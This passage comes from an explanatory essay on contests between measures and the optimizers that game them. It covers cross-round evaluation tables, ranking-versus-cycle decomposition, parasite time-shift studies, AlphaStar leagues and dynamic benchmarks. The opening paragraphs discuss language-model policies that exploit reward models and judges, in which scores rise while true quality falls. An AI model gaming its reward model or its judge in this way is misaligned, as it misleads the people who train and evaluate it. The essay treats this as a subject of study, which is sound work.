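Only the math problems have answers that don't depend on a judge's opinion. In the other experiments, an exploit that scored well with both the reward model and the judge would have counted as an improvement. Baldo and colleagues had two more language models grade the same counseling conversations, and both sets of grades indicated that the penalties helped, but language models may miss the same flaws. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias could not produce a curve that falls while the training scores rise. But the curve could still fall that way if the judge's errors changed along with the policy's answers.

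Simulated judges may also make the loop look more stable than it would be with people. The judge in Wolf and colleagues' experiment applied one fixed scoring function to every answer, and the small reward models had the same general form as that function. Human judges disagree with one another and change their minds, so a reward model would probably need more rounds to fit their judgments.

The effect of using small policies is harder to judge. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work in which policy size did not change the general shape of the rise and fall in quality. But a more capable policy might find exploits that a small one would miss, and most of these policies are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

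## Comparing every round with every other: cycles and progress in observed contests

Most of the experiments so far tested each optimizer mainly against the measure from its own round. The results can look the same whether a contest is escalating or cycling. Telling these apart requires saving every measure and every version of the optimizer, then testing each version on every measure. *GPT-Red* compared saved attackers and defenders in this way.

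### Two tables with the same diagonal

Suppose a contest has run for four rounds. Each entry below is the percentage of attempts in which the exploit from one round gets past the measure from the same or another round. The results from the contest itself lie on the diagonal. The numbers are invented.

| Escalation | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Measure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit 1 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
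| Exploit 2 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Exploit 3 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| Exploit 4 | 95 | 80 | 65 | 50 |

The second contest is a cycle, but in the first, each new exploit does better than the earlier ones against every measure, and each new measure does better than the earlier ones against every exploit.

| Cycle | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Measure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit 1 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
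| Exploit 2 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Exploit 3 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Exploit 4 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 |

Measure 1, which the designer abandoned three rounds ago, now stops the newest exploit nine times in ten. Exploit 1 would also work very well against the current measure.

Every entry on both diagonals is 50, so someone who recorded only each round's own result would think the two contests were identical. Comparing neighboring rounds doesn't distinguish them either, because in both tables an exploit does better against the previous measure than against its own, and worse against the next one. The difference appears only between rounds at least two apart.

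A contest can also drift without anything accumulating. If every exploit is new and every new measure stops only the exploit that prompted it, each exploit works against every measure except the one that follows it. The two far corners of the table distinguish this pattern from the others.

| Contest | Newest exploit against oldest measure | Oldest exploit against newest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation, or drift with old checks kept | Gets through | Fails |
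| Drift with old checks dropped | Gets through | Gets through |
| Cycle (as in the example) | Fails | Gets through |
| Settled | As in its own round | As in its own round |

### Splitting a table into a ranking and a remainder

Real tables are rarely this clean. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give a way to split any such table into a ranking part and a cyclic part. An exploit's *skill* is the average of its row minus the average of the whole table. A measure's *difficulty* is the average of the whole table minus the average of its column. The ranking part predicts that each entry will be

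overall average + skill − difficulty,

and the cyclic part is whatever this prediction misses.

In the escalation table, exploit 4 has a skill of 22.5 and measure 1 has a difficulty of −22.5. The predicted entry for that pair is 50 + 22.5 + 22.5 = 95, which matches the table exactly, as do the predictions for the other 15 entries. In the cycle table, every row and column averages 50, so all the skills and difficulties are zero and the cyclic part accounts for all the variation.

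The split is most useful for mixtures. Suppose a table is the average of these two. Exploit 4 then gets past measure 1 in 52.5 percent of attempts, almost the same as in its own round, so judging by the raw number, nothing seems to have changed. But the ranking part predicts 72.5 percent, and the remainder of −20 points shows that the old measure has recovered some of its value. The ranking part explains about 41 percent of the variation in this table, measured by squared deviations from the average.

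A large remainder doesn't always mean that old measures have started to work again. Suppose each exploit always gets past its own measure and all older measures, but never gets past newer ones. No old measure stops a new exploit, yet a third of the variation is in the remainder. The ranking part predicts that exploit 4 will get past measure 1 in 137.5 percent of attempts, which is impossible, and the remainder corrects this. The designer should therefore check whether the remainder comes from old measures stopping new exploits again.

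The averages also depend on which rounds are in the table. If the designer had saved three copies of measure 1 in the cycle table, exploit 2 would average 63 percent and exploit 4 would average 37, so a pure cycle would seem to contain a ranking. To avoid this, Balduzzi and colleagues propose treating the table as a zero-sum game and judging each player against the equilibrium mix of the others, which extra copies do not affect. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that this method may judge players on only a few of the available tasks and gives no way to count important tasks more heavily.

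A similar split exists when the players compete directly. Elo-type chess ratings, like Bradley–Terry reward models, predict each result from the difference between two scores, so they can't represent a cycle. In one set of results that Balduzzi and colleagues examined, a version of the Go program AlphaGo that used a value network beat a version that used a policy network 70 percent of the time. The policy version beat another program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the value version 60 percent of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings.

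Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between programs of this kind is the sum of a ranking part and a cyclic part. They also warn that a player who seems inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed, just as rock would seem useless to anyone who had seen only rock and paper.

### Parasites from different years

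Biologists call this test a *time-shift experiment*. The parasite is the optimizer and the host's defenses are the measure, although nobody designs them. The experiment requires organisms that scientists can store and revive, and some were already preserved in a pond in Belgium.

Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues dug up dormant eggs of a water flea, and spores of a bacterium that infects it, from pond mud (*Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, 2007). Each two-centimeter layer covered about two to four years, and the oldest was up to 39 years old. They hatched fleas from each layer and exposed them to bacteria from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

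| Bacteria, compared with the fleas | Average share of fleas infected |
|---|---|
| Older | 55% |
| Same age | 65% |
| Newer | 57% |

The newer bacteria infected the older fleas less well than bacteria of the fleas' own age did, although they should have done best if the contest had been escalating. They seem to have lost some of their ability to infect earlier fleas as they adapted to later ones. The pattern was fairly consistent, with bacteria of the same age as the fleas doing better than older bacteria in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than newer ones in 11. But the second of the two experiments, which used only one bacterial sample per layer, found no significant overall effect.

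Comparing only one layer in each direction is also too little to show a return to an earlier state, because drift in which hosts lose their old defenses could produce the same three numbers. The argument for a cycle rests partly on a simulation by Decaestecker and colleagues, in which the parasite's success rose and fell repeatedly as the time between the samples grew.

Other traits of the bacteria changed in one direction. Newer bacteria produced more spores and reduced the fleas' fertility more, although they were no better at infecting the fleas of their own time. A designer who recorded only how often exploits succeeded could similarly miss an increase in the damage each one did.

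### The spacing between samples

Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, work out what a time-shift experiment would find if hosts and parasites followed a regular cycle of length T. Leaving out the effect of pooling many generations in one sample, which only flattens the curve, the average rate of infection is

1/2 + k cos(2πD/T − C),

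where D is how much later the parasites lived than the hosts, k depends on the size of the swings, and C is how far the parasites lag behind the hosts. Suppose k is 0.2 and the lag is an eighth of a cycle. The same contest then gives three different impressions.

| Time between samples | Older parasites | Same age | Newer parasites | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eighth of a cycle | 50% | 64% | 70% | Escalation |
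| Half a cycle | 36% | 64% | 36% | Fluctuation |
| A full cycle | 64% | 64% | 64% | Settled |

The second row resembles the results from the pond. For the parasites to do best against hosts of their own time at any spacing, they must lag by less than a quarter of a cycle. Gandon and colleagues therefore infer that stronger selection or more genetic variation lets the pond bacteria adapt faster than the fleas.

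A designer usually doesn't know in advance how long the cycle is, or whether there is one. The designer therefore needs to compare this year's measure with those from several earlier years, not just with last year's or a single one from long ago.

### When escalation becomes expensive

Bacteria and the viruses that infect them (*phages*) go through many generations in a few days, so laboratories can follow them for longer. These contests often begin with escalation. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, the chance of a phage infecting the bacteria rose from 0.05 percent for phages from day 4 to 0.4 percent for day 8 and 1.5 percent for day 12. Later phages did better whichever day the bacteria came from, although the increase from day 8 to day 12 was not statistically significant.

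The pattern can change if the contest continues. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) found that escalation between one species of bacterium and its phage slowed over time, while fluctuation persisted and became more important. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes the change as happening over about sixty rounds. The proposed explanation is that defenses and attacks have greater disadvantages when they work against more opponents.

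This resembles the difference between a designer who can run every check at once and one who has to choose among them. Phages need new attacks as long as bacteria have the resources to keep their old defenses, but an old attack may work again once the bacteria can't keep them all. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues found in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* that extra nutrients reduced fluctuation in a contest of this kind, as one would expect if the resources needed for defense matter. Old forms of gaming might return for the same reason when a regulator's budget shrinks, even if nobody has invented anything new.

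Some contests end. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reviews early experiments, mostly with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, in which the contest stopped after half to one and a half cycles of defense and counter-defense. The bacteria had changed the surface molecules that the phages attached to, and the phages could not evolve a way around the change. The equivalent for a designer would be a check that removes a whole class of exploits.

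Laboratory conditions may favor escalation. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that phages from horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier. This pattern suggests fluctuation, whereas laboratory experiments with phages more often find escalation.

### Game-playing programs and their past versions

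A program that learns by *self-play* trains against its own latest version. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this assumes a player who beats the latest version will also beat the earlier ones. In a game with a large cyclic part, the program can keep beating its predecessor without getting better overall.

DeepMind had to deal with cycling when it trained AlphaStar, the agent described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each type of army has strengths and weaknesses against others. DeepMind, quoted in Inverse, explained that an agent can forget how to beat an old strategy and end up going in circles, as if from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. One remedy is a form of fictitious play, in which the agent trains against a mixture of all its past versions.

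That remedy wasn't enough to produce strong players. DeepMind (2019) therefore trained a league in which the main agents tried to beat everyone, while other agents, called *exploiters*, focused on exposing the main agents' flaws. The main agents also played more often against the opponents that gave them the most trouble. An archive of past exploits protects only against attacks somebody has already tried, so the exploiters helped by searching for new ones. A designer could do something similar by rerunning old attacks and also paying testers to game the current measure.

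Cycles may also become less of a problem as players improve. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, compared about 1,000 programs of varying strength in each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and used AlphaStar's agents for StarCraft II. They found an equilibrium among all the programs, set aside the programs it used, and repeated this with the rest. A large group set aside at one step means that many strategies of roughly equal strength balance one another, as in rock-paper-scissors. The groups were small among the weakest players, largest in the middle and small again at the top. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 records of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform.

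Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated learning with a population of fixed size. At each step they replaced the oldest member with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but large enough populations converged on the strongest strategies in almost all the experiments.

Two of the games that Czarnecki and colleagues tested did not follow this pattern. In Blotto, where players divide limited forces among several battlefields, the groups kept growing as skill increased. In the disc game, a purely cyclic game built for research, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people like to play games that reward practice, which would explain why popular games have a strong ranking part. Hospital targets are not chosen for that reason, and a regulator who divides a few inspectors among many possible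 kinds of gaming seems to face a problem more like Blotto than chess.

### A tournament between generators and discriminators

In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) tabulated the results of a contest between a measure and its optimizer. They trained a GAN on photographs of house numbers, saved 20 versions of the generator and 20 of the discriminator, and played every generator against every discriminator. A generator's score in each match was the share of images, real and generated, that the discriminator misjudged.

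Later generators were stronger overall, and their average scores rose in line with a standard measure of image quality. So this run made progress, even though other GANs rotate or hop between clusters. But an average or a rating can hide a cyclic part. The matches also judged images one at a time, so a generator that produced only a few kinds of good image could do well. Cycling between kinds of image might therefore go unnoticed.

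Olsson and colleagues also tried to save computation by skipping matches between versions from distant stages of training. The ratings still tracked the generator's improvement. But an old discriminator might beat a new generator in those skipped matches, so a designer looking for cycles should run them first.

### Benchmarks that annotators keep revising

Benchmarks for AI systems form a long public series of revised measures. Many revisions replace a test with a harder one when the leading systems approach the maximum score, and interest in the old test fades. If the newest systems would still do well on the old test, the contest has not cycled, and a table comparing every round with every other would look like escalation.

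*Dynamic benchmarks* change more continuously. Annotators look for examples that the current model gets wrong and add them to the benchmark, and developers then train a new model on the enlarged set. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) ask in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* how far this process can reduce the error rate.

Suppose first that each new model gets everything in the benchmark right and that annotators find all of its mistakes elsewhere. Then no two models in the series make the same mistake, so a majority vote among any three is always correct.

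Real models get some share ε of the benchmark wrong. The bounds below assume that the original examples are representative of all cases. Half of the second benchmark is these examples, and the other half is the first model's mistakes. A model that gets a share ε of this benchmark wrong can repeat at most a share 2ε of those mistakes, so the first two models are both wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. A majority vote fails only where at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most 11ε². If ε is 1 percent, the vote is wrong in at most 0.11 percent of cases.

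Shirali and colleagues prove that, after that, the worst-case error can remain at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds follow and however the votes are weighted. The difficulty is that a model can lose what it learned in earlier rounds. After 19 revisions, an equally weighted benchmark has 20 parts, each worth 5 percent of the total. A model with an error of 5 percent could get one whole part wrong, such as all the mistakes that annotators collected in the first round. Keeping old exploits in the benchmark is therefore not enough if the designer looks only at the total score. Reporting a separate score for each round's examples would reveal the problem.

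Simulations suggest that progress can also stall in less contrived cases. Shirali and colleagues ran 100 simulated benchmarks on small photographs and 50 on pairs of sentences, each time giving more weight to examples that the latest model had got wrong. The error of the majority vote leveled off above zero, even though they chose the examples so that a perfect classifier existed. They tracked the total error, which doesn't show whether the same examples kept coming back.

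Mistaken labels make matters worse. If annotators label some examples at random, no model can learn them, so they keep looking like valuable discoveries. If their share exceeds the model's usual error rate, they can come to make up a substantial part of the benchmark. Low scores would then suggest a demanding test, even though many of the failures came from wrong labels.

A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times, each time adding the mistakes of the earlier majority votes, and then takes a vote among the results. This lowers the error to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds. Shirali and colleagues knew of no dynamic benchmark that had run for more than 20 rounds.

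### Growing ability and missing measures

In a series of benchmarks, the optimizer changes for reasons unrelated to the revisions. Newer AI systems have more computing power and better training methods, so they may score higher on every version of a test, old or new. The ranking part of the table includes all of these gains as skill, so the designer can't use it to work out how much the revisions contributed, or whether the higher scores come from better gaming or from real improvement. Answering the second question requires an outside check on quality.

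An experimenter can keep ability constant by taking several copies of one model, letting each adapt to a different measure for the same length of time, and then testing every copy on every measure. Wolf and colleagues partly controlled for ability by restarting the policy from the same point in each round, but nobody can restart a school or a hospital this way.

Old measures and old optimizers are also hard to recover. An exam board can give this year's pupils a paper from ten years ago but can't give this year's paper to the pupils of ten years ago, so half of the table stays empty. The other half may still be enough to detect a return, since the bottom row is 95, 80, 65 and 50 in the escalation table and 10, 50, 90 and 50 in the cycle table. But pupils could also do badly on the old paper because the syllabus has changed, and the board would have to rule this out before concluding that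 the old paper had detected a new kind of gaming.

The data for a hospital target may no longer exist once a regulator has dropped the target. Spam filtering would be easier to study, because an archive can preserve both the messages and the filters. The useful test would be to run today's successful spam through the old filters and old spam through today's filter. Counting how often old tricks reappear would not be enough, since spammers may keep sending messages that no longer get through.
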